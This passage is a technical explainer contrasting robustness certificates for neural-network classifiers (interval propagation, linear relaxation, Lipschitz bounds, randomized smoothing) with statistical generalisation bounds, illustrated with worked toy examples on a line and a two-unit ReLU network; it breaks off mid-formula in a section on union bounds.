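# Robustness certificates around training points and statistical generalisation bounds in machine learning

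## What a robustness certificate promises and what a generalisation bound promises

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". In supervised machine learning, a training algorithm picks that function by adjusting the parameters of a model, today usually a neural network, until its answers agree with a training set of n example inputs, each paired with its correct class (its label). Agreement on those examples is of little use by itself, because people want to use the classifier on inputs that nobody has labelled yet and want some assurance about how it behaves on them.

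A robustness certificate is a proof that one trained classifier gives the same answer at every point of a small region around one input. A generalisation bound is a theorem that, with high probability over the draw of the data, the classifier's error, averaged over new data from the same source, stays below some number.

Certifying a region around each training point does not establish that the model is right nearly everywhere, even if the regions together fill the input space. Two training points on a line are enough to show why.

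### Errors, distributions and distances

An input x is a list of d numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, d is 150,528. The classifier assigns x the class f(x). A loss function scores f(x) against the label of x. Here the loss is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, so the average loss is the error rate.

Training error is the error rate on the training set. Population error is the average error over the idealised distribution that labelled examples come from. We don't have access to that distribution, so we can't compute population error exactly. We usually estimate it with held-out data, m further labelled examples that played no part in choosing or training the model. Keeping these examples separate matters because, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), once a model has trained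 on a point, that point is no longer equivalent to a fresh one.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the model's answer. Many trained networks are vulnerable to perturbations that a person looking at the image cannot see. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that these perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so ordinary testing misses them.

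Whether a change is "small" depends on how distance is measured. The two standard measures are the largest change in any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm) and the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm), and they can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and every value in the photograph shifts by 1/255, one step of an ordinary image file. The largest change in any coordinate is about 0.004, but the Euclidean length is about 1.5. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 instead gives a distance of 1 in both norms, so this second change is larger in the ℓ∞ norm but smaller in the ℓ2 norm. A radius is therefore meaningful only when the norm is specified.

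### The certificate

In symbols, a certificate of radius r at the input x is a proof that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

A robustness certificate at x guarantees that the classifier gives every point within distance r of x the same class that it gives x. This guarantee involves neither the true class of x nor a probability. It concerns one classifier and the neighbourhood of one point.

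The certified radius of x is the largest distance within which anyone has proved that the predicted class stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats it as a lower bound on the usually unknown distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted class. An attack searches for a nearby input that changes the class, and any it finds gives an upper bound on that distance. An attack that finds nothing may only have searched poorly, whereas a certificate rules out such inputs throughout the region, including at points no search would have reached.

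Certification methods, which the next section explains, should be sound, meaning that they never certify a false claim. Some are also complete, meaning that they can prove every true claim given enough time. Most methods that run on large networks are sound but incomplete, so a missing certificate is only weak evidence that the answer changes nearby. The method may just be too crude to prove that it doesn't. Brau and colleagues add that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network can be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier is easy to certify, because a formula gives the exact distance from any input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

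The proof applies to an ideal function, but a computer runs an approximation of it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) therefore distinguishes the ideal radius from the candidate radius that a program computes in floating-point arithmetic. The candidate radius may be unsound. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier certifiers were unsound in ways that an attacker could exploit, and that some relied on an approximation with no guarantee of soundness. They wrote a certifier and formally verified its code.

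In a popular method from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the certified classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The program can only estimate this vote by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The randomness comes from the noise the program draws, not from the data.

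### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually evaluate a whole model by its certified accuracy, which is the share of a labelled dataset on which the model is both correct and certified at a stated radius. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, because certifying a larger radius is a stronger claim. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which random guessing scores 0.1%, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The model that reached 49% had an ordinary accuracy of 67%.

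Certified accuracy counts only the inputs that are both certified and correctly classified, so it can be lower than the share of inputs with a certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran randomized smoothing on ImageNet at radius 0.14 and certified 70.06% of the images, but certified accuracy was 56.08%. About 14% of all images, or one in five of those certified, therefore had a valid certificate for the wrong class.

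Certified accuracy is measured on one trained network and one dataset, and it can change when either does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that changing only the random seed of training shifts certified robustness by more than many of the published improvements in the field. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on another, but this relationship was weak for a task of identifying frost on Mars.

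### The bound

A typical generalisation bound has the form

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + B,

where R(f) is population error, R̂(f) is training error and B is a term that shrinks as n grows. Read aloud: if many people each drew their own training set of size n from the same source and each trained a model on it, then in all but a fraction δ of cases the population error would be at most the training error plus B.

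The δ is the chance of drawing a training set that makes the model look more accurate than it is, not the chance that a particular prediction is wrong. The bound gives no guarantee about any particular prediction. It can hold even if a model with a population error of 1% makes all its mistakes on one rare kind of input.

B has to be larger than a pollster's margin of error, because the algorithm chose f after seeing the sample. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, give the extreme case: a function that returns the right label on every training point and the wrong one everywhere else. Its training error is 0 and its population error is 1. A margin that is valid for one function fixed in advance gives no protection against this, so the theorem must cover every function that the algorithm might have picked. When there are N candidates, their tutorial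 derives

B = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Richer families of models need other measures of size, which a later section covers. Held-out data removes the need for such a measure. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, assume a network fixed independently of the m points used to evaluate it, so the factor N drops out of the formula.

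All of this assumes that the data are iid, meaning that every point, including future inputs, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that nobody can verify this, even in principle. They prefer to start with an inequality that doesn't involve probability, in which error on new data is at most error on old data plus a measure of how dissimilar the two datasets are. They bring in probability only at the end, as one possible reason to expect the dissimilarity to be small. This approach still needs an assumption about the future, but it shows where that assumption enters.

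| | Robustness certificate | Generalisation bound |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | Nothing in the data; with randomized smoothing, the noise that the program draws | The draw of the training set |
| What the claim ranges over | Every point within r of one input | The average over a distribution, usually for all candidate models at once |
| Is a label needed? | No, except to report certified accuracy | Yes, for every training point |
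| Is a distribution assumed? | No | Yes, and the same one for old and new data |
| What can fail | Rounding or approximation makes the program unsound; the method misses a true claim; the radius is too small to matter | The sample is one of the unlucky fraction δ; new data come from elsewhere; the bound is vacuous |

### Two training points on a line

Suppose each input is a single number drawn uniformly from the interval 0 to 1. The true class is A below 0.4 and B at 0.4 or above. The training set has two points, 0.2 labelled A and 0.8 labelled B, and the algorithm returns a model that switches from A to B at 0.5, halfway between them. The training error is zero, and the switch point is a reasonable choice given only those two points.

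The certificates are easy to compute because the model's answer changes only at 0.5. Each training point lies 0.3 from that threshold, so each has a certified radius of 0.3. (Strictly, the point 0.2 is certified only for radii below 0.3, since the model answers B at 0.5 itself.) The two certified regions meet at 0.5 and together cover the whole interval.

Yet the model is wrong on every input from 0.4 up to 0.5, which is 10% of all inputs. Both certificates are still true, because each guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same within its region. The region around 0.2 extends past 0.4, where the true class changes but the model's answer does not.

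Certifying the unseen input 0.45 directly gives a radius of 0.05, its distance from the switching point. The certificate is valid because the model predicts A everywhere within that radius, but the true class there is B, so all of those predictions are wrong.

At radius 0.25, certified accuracy is 100% on the two training points but 50% over the distribution, since only inputs up to 0.25 or from 0.75 are far enough from the switch to be certified. At radius 0.05, certified accuracy over the distribution is 85%. Another 5% of inputs are certified but misclassified, and the remaining 10% are too close to the switch to be certified.

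Trusting only certified radii above 0.1 would avoid every error in this example, but only because of where the errors happen to lie. If the true class were also B on the stretch from 0 to 0.1, the training points, the model and every certificate would be unchanged, but the model would be wrong on inputs with certified radii of 0.4 and more.

A generalisation bound limits the same model's population error. Suppose the algorithm chooses among 101 possible switching points, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and δ is 0.05. With n = 2 the formula gives B ≈ 1.38, so the population error is at most 138%, a vacuous bound because it is true of any model. With n = 1,000, B falls to about 0.062. Training would then be very unlikely to produce a model that switches at 0.5, because about 100 of the 1,000 points would fall between 0.4 and 0.5, where it would misclassify them. The chance that all the training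 points miss that strip is 81% for two random points and below 1% for 44. More data therefore expose the error, which larger certified radii around the same two points could not do. But the bound limits only the size of the mistaken region. It doesn't show that the region lies just above 0.4, or whether the model is right at 0.45.

### Constant and correct

It would be a mistake to conclude from the example that certificates stop working away from the training data. A program can compute one at any input, labelled or not, and Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use: the system receives an input, runs the certifier on it, and withholds the prediction if no certificate comes back. It doesn't even matter that an adversary may have altered the input first. If the altered input has a certificate of radius r and the original lies within r of it, then both have the same predicted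 class. (Where the permitted change has a direction, such as inserting words into a text, the certificate must cover the reverse change, deleting them.)

Certainty about correctness does not carry over from training points to unlabelled ones. A training point comes with a label, so anyone can check the prediction there before certifying it. Walker and Lomuscio accordingly define verification as checking whether the model returns the true label y of x at every point of the region. At 0.45 there is no label to check. Brau and colleagues note that where a model is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees only that it remains so throughout a neighbourhood. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) gives the limiting case of a function that assigns every input the same class, which has a certificate everywhere, at any radius, but is useless.

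A label at the centre of a ball gives the true class only at that point. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of failure that the literature had often conflated. "Constant in the ball" risk is the probability that some point within r of a random input x gets a prediction different from the true class of x. "Exact in the ball" risk is the probability that some point within r gets a prediction different from that point's own true class. Measuring the first requires one label per ball, while measuring the second requires the true class at points that no dataset contains.

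On the line, with r = 0.05, the constant-in-the-ball risk is 15% and the exact-in-the-ball risk is 20%. The gap is much wider if the points 0.2 and 0.8 each have probability one half and r = 0.25. The constant-in-the-ball risk is then zero, because the model is correct at both points and both are certified. The exact-in-the-ball risk is one half, because only the ball around 0.2 reaches into the strip where the model errs.

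Gourdeau and colleagues criticise the constant-in-the-ball measure because it can assign nonzero risk to a perfect model. A model that switched at exactly 0.4 would never be wrong, but its constant-in-the-ball risk at r = 0.05 would still be 10%, because inputs near a real boundary should change class when they cross it. Certified accuracy has the same flaw. The usual defence is that r should be too small for the true class to change within that distance. This is plausible for changes that a person cannot see, but it is an assumption about the world that no certifier checks.

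Proving that a label is correct at an unlabelled point requires a different assumption, about which rules could be the true one. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) uses training points as the proof. Suppose we know that the true rule labels points on a line A up to some threshold and B after it. Then a training point at 0.8 with label B proves that 0.9 has class B, because every such rule that gives B at 0.8 also gives B at 0.9. If one training label might be wrong, the proof needs two such training points.

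Balcan and colleagues attach a radius to guarantees of this kind. For the input 0.9, the radius is 0.1, the distance down to 0.8, whereas the certificate of constancy had a radius of 0.4. Under the single-switch assumption, the two training points are enough to prove the class of every input up to 0.2 and every input from 0.8, which is 40% of the interval. They don't prove the class of 0.45, because a switch at 0.3 and a switch at 0.6 both fit the training data but give that input different classes. If the assumption is false, as it would be with the extra stretch of B from 0 to 0.1, the method would wrongly "prove" that 0.05 has class A.

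## Proofs about one network near one input

For the model on the line, each certificate took one subtraction because the model switched class at a single known point. Nobody has a formula for the decision boundary of a large neural network, and a region around an input contains too many points to test one by one. Certification methods instead prove a limit on how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes can shrink anywhere in the region.

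A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the problem as finding the minimum difference between the score of the class in question and the score of any other class, over all inputs in the region. If that minimum is positive, the network predicts the class in question for every input in the region.

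A failed attack does not prove that every small change to an input leaves the network's classification the same. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example using a picture of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, found no change within radius 0.1 that made a small network misclassify the picture. An exhaustive search at the same radius found a change that made the network classify it as a two.

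### Searching every on/off pattern

Most certification methods were designed for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and returns that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is "on" when the sum is positive and "off" when it isn't. Here is a network with two inputs and two such units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

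score = h1 − h2

A positive score means class A, and any other score means class B. At the input (0.6, 0.2), the two sums are 0.4 and −0.2, so h1 is 0.4, h2 is 0, the score is 0.4 and the class is A. How large can r be before moving each coordinate by at most r can change the class?

Once we fix which units are on, the score is a linear formula.

| Units on | Score |
|---|---|
| h1 only | x1 − x2 |
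| h1 and h2 | 1 − 2·x2 |
| h2 only | 1 − x1 − x2 |
| neither | 0 |

When r = 0.18, x1 runs from 0.42 to 0.78 and x2 from 0.02 to 0.38. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.04, so h1 is on throughout the region and only the top two rows apply. With h2 off, the lowest score is 0.04, at the corner (0.42, 0.38). With h2 on, the score is at least 0.24. The true minimum is therefore 0.04, and every input in the region has class A. The same reasoning works for any r below 0.2. At r = 0.2, the region includes (0.4, 0.4), where the score is 0 and the class is B.

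A network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k on/off patterns, so checking them all is practical only for tiny networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for deciding whether linear equations and inequalities have a solution. The algorithm searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region that breaks the property. It represents each ReLU's incoming sum and outgoing value as separate variables, lets them disagree temporarily, and repairs violated constraints one at a time. In the experiments, it split a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if the unit still needed repair after five attempts. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough, because the resulting tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

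Katz and colleagues tried this on 45 prototype networks for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns. For one property, Reluplex completed the proof on 41 of the networks, with about 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on the other four. Given enough time, a complete method can return either a proof or an input that violates the property, and for another property Reluplex returned a violating input.

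When the search finds no counterexample, a sceptic may want independent evidence that none exists. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a record that a second, simpler program can check. The record is a tree with a case split at each branching point and, at each leaf, a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

For the small network at r = 0.18, the tree needs one split, on h2. Suppose some input in the region had class B with h2 off. Then x1 − x2 ≤ 0. In the region, x1 ≥ 0.42 and x2 ≤ 0.38, and adding the three inequalities gives 0.04 ≤ 0, a contradiction. Suppose instead that the input had class B with h2 on. Then 1 − 2·x2 ≤ 0, and adding twice the inequality x2 ≤ 0.38 gives 1 ≤ 0.76, also a contradiction. A reader can check both sums without knowing how the search ran.

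### Interval propagation

Exact search can take time exponential in the number of units. Interval bound propagation avoids this by not splitting the problem into cases. It replaces every number in the network with a range that must contain it, and passes the ranges forward from layer to layer.

Gowal and colleagues write each set of ranges as a vector of midpoints c and a vector of half-widths s. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns c into Wc + b and s into |W|s, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range separately. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

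In the small network, the interval for each sum has half-width 2r. At r = 0.1, the first sum lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the second between −0.4 and 0, so h2 is 0. The score therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Since it is always positive, the input has a certificate for r = 0.1.

At r = 0.18 the first sum lies between 0.04 and 0.76 and the second between −0.56 and 0.16. So h1 is at least 0.04, h2 is at most 0.16, and the lower limit on the score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. This limit is sound, since it is below the true minimum of 0.04. The network is robust at this radius because the true minimum is positive, but interval propagation cannot show this because its lower limit is negative.

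The unit h1 is smallest at (0.42, 0.38) and h2 is largest at (0.78, 0.38), so no single input produces both extremes. Interval propagation still combines them because it treats the two units as if they could vary independently, although both depend on x1. For this input, the method works only up to r = 0.15, three quarters of the true distance.

The same mistake can occur at the last layer of a network with many classes. Bounding two class scores separately may pair the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, even though those values occur at different inputs. Gowal and colleagues reduce this error by folding the subtraction of the two scores into the final layer's weights, so that the program bounds the difference directly, but this helps only with the last step. The bounds are often very loose on networks trained in the ordinary way, and researchers get useful ones mainly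 by training networks to suit the method.

### Straight lines in place of bends

Linear relaxation tracks how each unit depends on the input. It bounds each ReLU with straight lines above and below, instead of a range of numbers, and carries those lines through the network. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version, which chooses the lines separately for each unit and also handles smooth units such as the sigmoid.

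Return to r = 0.18. The unit h1 is on throughout, so it equals x1 − x2 exactly and needs no approximation. The sum entering h2 lies between −0.56 and 0.16, and over that range the graph of the ReLU bends at 0. The straight line joining the two ends of the graph lies on or above it everywhere in between:

h2 ≤ (2/9)(x1 + x2 − 0.44)

The slope is 0.16 divided by the width of the range, 0.72. Since the score subtracts h2, an upper limit on h2 gives a lower limit on the score:

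score ≥ x1 − x2 − (2/9)(x1 + x2 − 0.44)

The right-hand side is linear in x1 and x2, so its minimum is at a corner of the region, here (0.42, 0.38). Its value there is 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04. This bound is much better than −0.12, because the program now evaluates both units at the same input. It is still too low to certify, because the line gives h2 a value of 0.08 at that corner, where its true value is 0.

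*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general procedure. The program starts from the score and works backwards, replacing each ReLU by one of its lines until only the input coordinates remain. It uses the lower line for units with a positive weight and the upper line for those with a negative weight. The lower line can pass through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1. Every such slope gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a looser one, so Xu and colleagues adjust the slopes by gradient methods, much as one trains a network, to raise the lower limit as far as they can.

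A bound of −0.04 does not prove robustness, so the program returns to splitting and combines it with bounding, a method usually called branch and bound. It computes a quick bound over the whole region and stops if that bound is positive. Otherwise, it splits the region or one undecided unit and bounds each part. Here, the bound is 0.04 when h2 is off and 0.24 when h2 is on. Both are positive, so a single split certifies the input. The overall lower bound is the smaller of the two, which in this case equals the true minimum.

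| Method | Lower limit at r = 0.1 | Lower limit at r = 0.18 | Certifies up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.167 |
| Relaxation with a split on h2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that earlier exact methods were special cases of branch and bound. Branch and bound is sound because a sound bound on every part of the problem gives a sound bound on the whole.

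Xu and colleagues point out that completeness is harder to achieve. Splitting many units can create a case that no input satisfies, such as one unit being on and another off when the weights make that impossible. A relaxation that does not account for the conflict may give a negative bound for this empty case, and the search then cannot produce a proof even after splitting every unit. Their program therefore uses linear programming to detect empty cases, but only when necessary. A later refinement, β-CROWN, includes the conditions of each split in the bound itself through adjustable penalties. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this combination of relaxation and splitting as the state of the art.

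In practice these programs run with a time limit, so even a complete method can return no answer. If neither their exact solver nor a subsequent relaxation settled a test image in time, Gowal and colleagues counted it as successfully attacked. Certified accuracy is then a lower bound on the share of images on which the network is correct and robust, and the gap depends on the network as well as the verifier. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that networks trained against attacks withstand them well in tests, but that verifiers fail to certify these networks in reasonable time.

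### Lipschitz certificates

A quite different approach ignores the on/off patterns and limits how steep the network can be. Suppose the predicted class leads the runner-up by a margin M at the input x, and the difference between their scores has Lipschitz constant L, so that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. To lose the lead, an input must move at least M/L. For Euclidean distance, then,

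certified radius = M / L.

Strictly, the program has to check every other class, since a third-place class whose score changes quickly may overtake the top class sooner than the runner-up does. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a separate constant for each pair of classes. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) also gives a version that needs only one constant for the whole list of scores. The difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the list does, so the radius becomes M divided by the product of √2 and that constant.

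Finding the exact constant of a large network is intractable, but an upper bound is easy to compute. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. A ReLU has constant 1. The constant of a layer of weights is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. In the small network, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the final subtraction has constant √2, so L is at most 2. The margin at (0.6, 0.2) is 0.4, so the certified Euclidean radius is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

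The true Euclidean distance to class B is about 0.283. The product is exact here, because the network does have slope 2 where both units are on. But the shortest path to class B runs straight to (0.4, 0.4), and h2 is off all along it, so the score falls by only √2 per unit of distance. The certificate therefore allows for a steeper descent than any on that path.

In larger networks, certified radii are usually too small mainly because the layers' constants are multiplied together. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much this mattered in a network trained without special measures. Their computed constant was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the slope near each image instead of the global slope would have increased the radius by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest successful attack was 1.82 times that larger radius. These figures are estimates, because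 the slopes came from a search and the true maximum may be higher. Even so, multiplying the constants appears to have reduced the radius far more than using one constant for all inputs did.

Researchers who want useful Lipschitz certificates therefore build the limit into the network, usually by designing layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends such designs to models with billions of parameters. Brau and colleagues note, however, that even a network with constant 1 may give certificates that are correct but close to zero if its training ignored the margin. They add that a large margin does not show robustness without a known constant, because a steep network can lose that margin over a very short distance.

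Power iteration, a common way to find a layer's spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early would underestimate the norm and report too large a radius. Murray instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and tracks its rounding error, so stopping early only makes the reported radius smaller.

### Randomized smoothing

Unlike the methods so far, which all require access to the network's internals, the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues uses only the network's outputs. However, it certifies a different classifier from the one it starts with.

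Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. To classify x, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, ask f for the class, and repeat. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often over all possible noise. Write pA for the probability of that class and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class at every point within Euclidean distance

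R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With two classes pB is 1 − pA, and the formula shortens to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

The proof for two classes uses only one fact about f, which is that it outputs A on a share pA of the noisy copies of x. Among all classifiers with that property, the one that outputs A least often when the input is shifted by a vector v has a flat boundary perpendicular to v, with class B on the side v points towards. Its share of A outputs after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖v‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). The share for f is at least as large, so A remains the majority output for any shift shorter than this.

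Because such a worst case exists, improving the formula requires knowing more about f than its class probabilities. For a particular f, the true distance may be larger than R.

The result is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. Cohen and colleagues cite later work showing that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any f. The difference between two such quantities then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by that constant gives R again. Adding noise therefore supplies a known limit on the slope for an arbitrary network, as careful design does for a Lipschitz network.

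If f is the small network, σ = 0.1 and the input is (0.6, 0.2), then the probability of class A is 99.66%, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.71, and R is 0.271. This is larger than the Lipschitz radius of 0.2, which applies to the network itself. The radius of 0.271 applies only to the vote, so it does not certify the network when it is deployed without the vote.

Nobody can calculate pA for a realistic network, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then draw 100,000 new copies, compute a lower confidence limit on pA, and use it in the formula in place of the true value. The new copies are necessary because the class may have won the first vote partly by luck, which would bias its share of that vote upwards. If the lower limit is not above one half, the program abstains. Suppose the network classifies 99,664 of the 100,000 copies of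 (0.6, 0.2) as A. The lower limit is then about 99.60%, and the certified radius drops from 0.271 to about 0.265.

Finite sampling also caps the certified radius. If f returned class A everywhere, the true radius would be infinite, but 100,000 unanimous votes only support a lower limit of about 99.993% on the probability of A, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A larger σ raises the cap, but the added noise hides more of the image and lowers accuracy.

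The program treats all the other classes as one class with probability 1 − pA, so it needs the winning class to have a majority. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a separate estimate for the runner-up can certify a positive radius even when the winning class has less than half the votes. The confidence calculation then needs more care, because the estimates depend on one another.

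The theorem is exact, and the uncertainty comes from estimating pA. Cohen and colleagues allow each certificate a failure probability of 0.001, so certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. This randomness comes from the noise and not from the data, so an analyst who distrusts a certificate can recompute it for the same image with new or additional noise samples. Repeating the calculation for a generalisation bound on the same training set would not correct for an unlucky sample of training data.

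Cohen and colleagues observe that an attacker can move an input, still within the certified radius, to a point where f's votes split almost evenly. The ideal vote still returns the right class there, but a program that sees only a sample of the votes may be unable to tell which class won, in which case it abstains. The certificate rules out a change of class but doesn't guarantee that the deployed program will give an answer.

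### The limits of the region

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast certificates, which hold against every attack within the region, with defences that were built against particular attacks and have repeatedly been broken by new ones. If an attacker really is limited to small changes in the stated norm, a certificate guarantees that the attack will fail, provided that the proof covers the program that actually runs.

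That proviso can matter, because the certifier that Tobler and colleagues formally verified computes in exact arithmetic, while the networks it certifies run with rounding. Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained networks and found them only at radii up to about two millionths, far too small to matter. Murray then altered a digit classifier as an adversary who controls the weights could, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. The two changes almost entirely cancel in exact arithmetic and leave every Lipschitz constant the same, but they cause large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered network still scored 98.33% on the test images, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the radius that the running network put in a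 different class. The remedy is to require a margin large enough to also exceed a proved limit on the rounding error across the whole region.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) go further in *No Soundness in the Real World* and argue that the deployed network is a different mathematical object from the one that verifiers analyse. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Different machines may do such sums in different orders. Szász and colleagues built networks whose hidden behaviour depends on these differences, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Both attacks require someone to tamper with the weights. The gap is probably harmless for a network from a trusted source, but a buyer who wants a certificate because they don't trust the source can't assume so.

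The choice of norm matters even when the arithmetic is correct. If (0.6, 0.2) is an image with two pixels, its mirror image is (0.2, 0.6), which differs by 0.4 in each pixel, twice the largest radius that anyone could certify. A person might well call the two images the same, but the network gives them different classes. Cullen and colleagues make this point about rotating and shifting real photographs, which changes many pixel values a lot but leaves the content the same.

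The mirrored input also has a certificate, for class B at radius 0.2. If both pictures should be classified as A, this is another wrong prediction with a certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that deliberately produces this situation by making large but inconspicuous changes to an image. The altered images received the wrong class and a large certified radius. The certificates were still correct, because each altered image lay outside the certified region around the original.

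Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot show whether an input is clean or attacked. They also warn against showing certificates to untrusted users, since an attacker who knows the certified radius can skip all perturbations smaller than it.

A certificate at one input also does not carry over to the next. Lipschitz certification comes closest, because its constant holds everywhere and the program computes it only once. But the certified radius comes from dividing the input's margin by that constant, so the program cannot compute the radius until it has the input.

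## Probability theorems about error on data from the same source

Estimating how often predictions are right requires labelled examples and a theorem about how far the error rate on a sample can fall below the error rate on the whole distribution. A program can certify each new input as it arrives, but these certificates don't provide that estimate, however many there are.

### Counting errors on held-out data

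The losses of a classifier f on m held-out examples are independent, and their expected value is the population error R(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the held-out error rate is too low by t or more:

P(R(f) − held-out error ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2mt²).

The proof bounds the probability that the m shortfalls add up to mt or more, where the shortfall of an example is R(f) minus the loss on that example. For any positive number λ, this probability is at most exp(−λmt) times the expected value of exp(λ × the sum of the shortfalls). Because the examples are independent, this expected value is a product of m expected values, one for each example, and each is at most exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(−λmt + mλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2mt²).

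Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t gives the held-out bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ held-out error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 3.9 percentage points. A model that gets 50 of the 1,000 examples wrong therefore has a population error of at most 8.9%, with 95% confidence. Halving the added term requires four times as much data.

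Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, but plain error counts allow a tighter bound. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the exact binomial calculation. The bound is the largest error rate at which the model would still have probability δ of making as few mistakes as it did, or fewer. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6.3% for 50 mistakes in 1,000 examples. For no mistakes it is 0.3%, because a model with a 0.3% error rate gets 1,000 examples right in a row about 5% of the time.

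Neither formula includes the number of parameters or the training method. The bound also applies to the deployed model itself, but the m labelled examples can't be used to train it.

### The price of choosing

Training data can't replace held-out data in this formula, because the algorithm chose f for its low error on the training data. Suppose a million classifiers each answer a two-class question by a fixed random rule, so that every one has a population error of 50%. On 1,000 labelled examples, the classifier with the fewest errors will have an error rate of about 42.3%. Adding 3.9 points gives an upper bound of 46.2%, which is below its population error.

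The union bound fixes this by dividing δ among the candidates. If each of N classifiers has at most a δ/N chance that its error exceeds its bound, the chance that this happens for any of them is at most δ. Putting δ/N into Hoeffding's formula gives the ln N term that Bousquet and colleagues derive. For a million candidates, the margin grows to 9.2 percentage points, and the luckiest classifier gets a valid bound of 51.5%.

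The shares needn't be equal. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fix a prior P before seeing the data, with the values P(f) adding up to at most 1, and allot δ·P(f) to each candidate. The margin for f becomes

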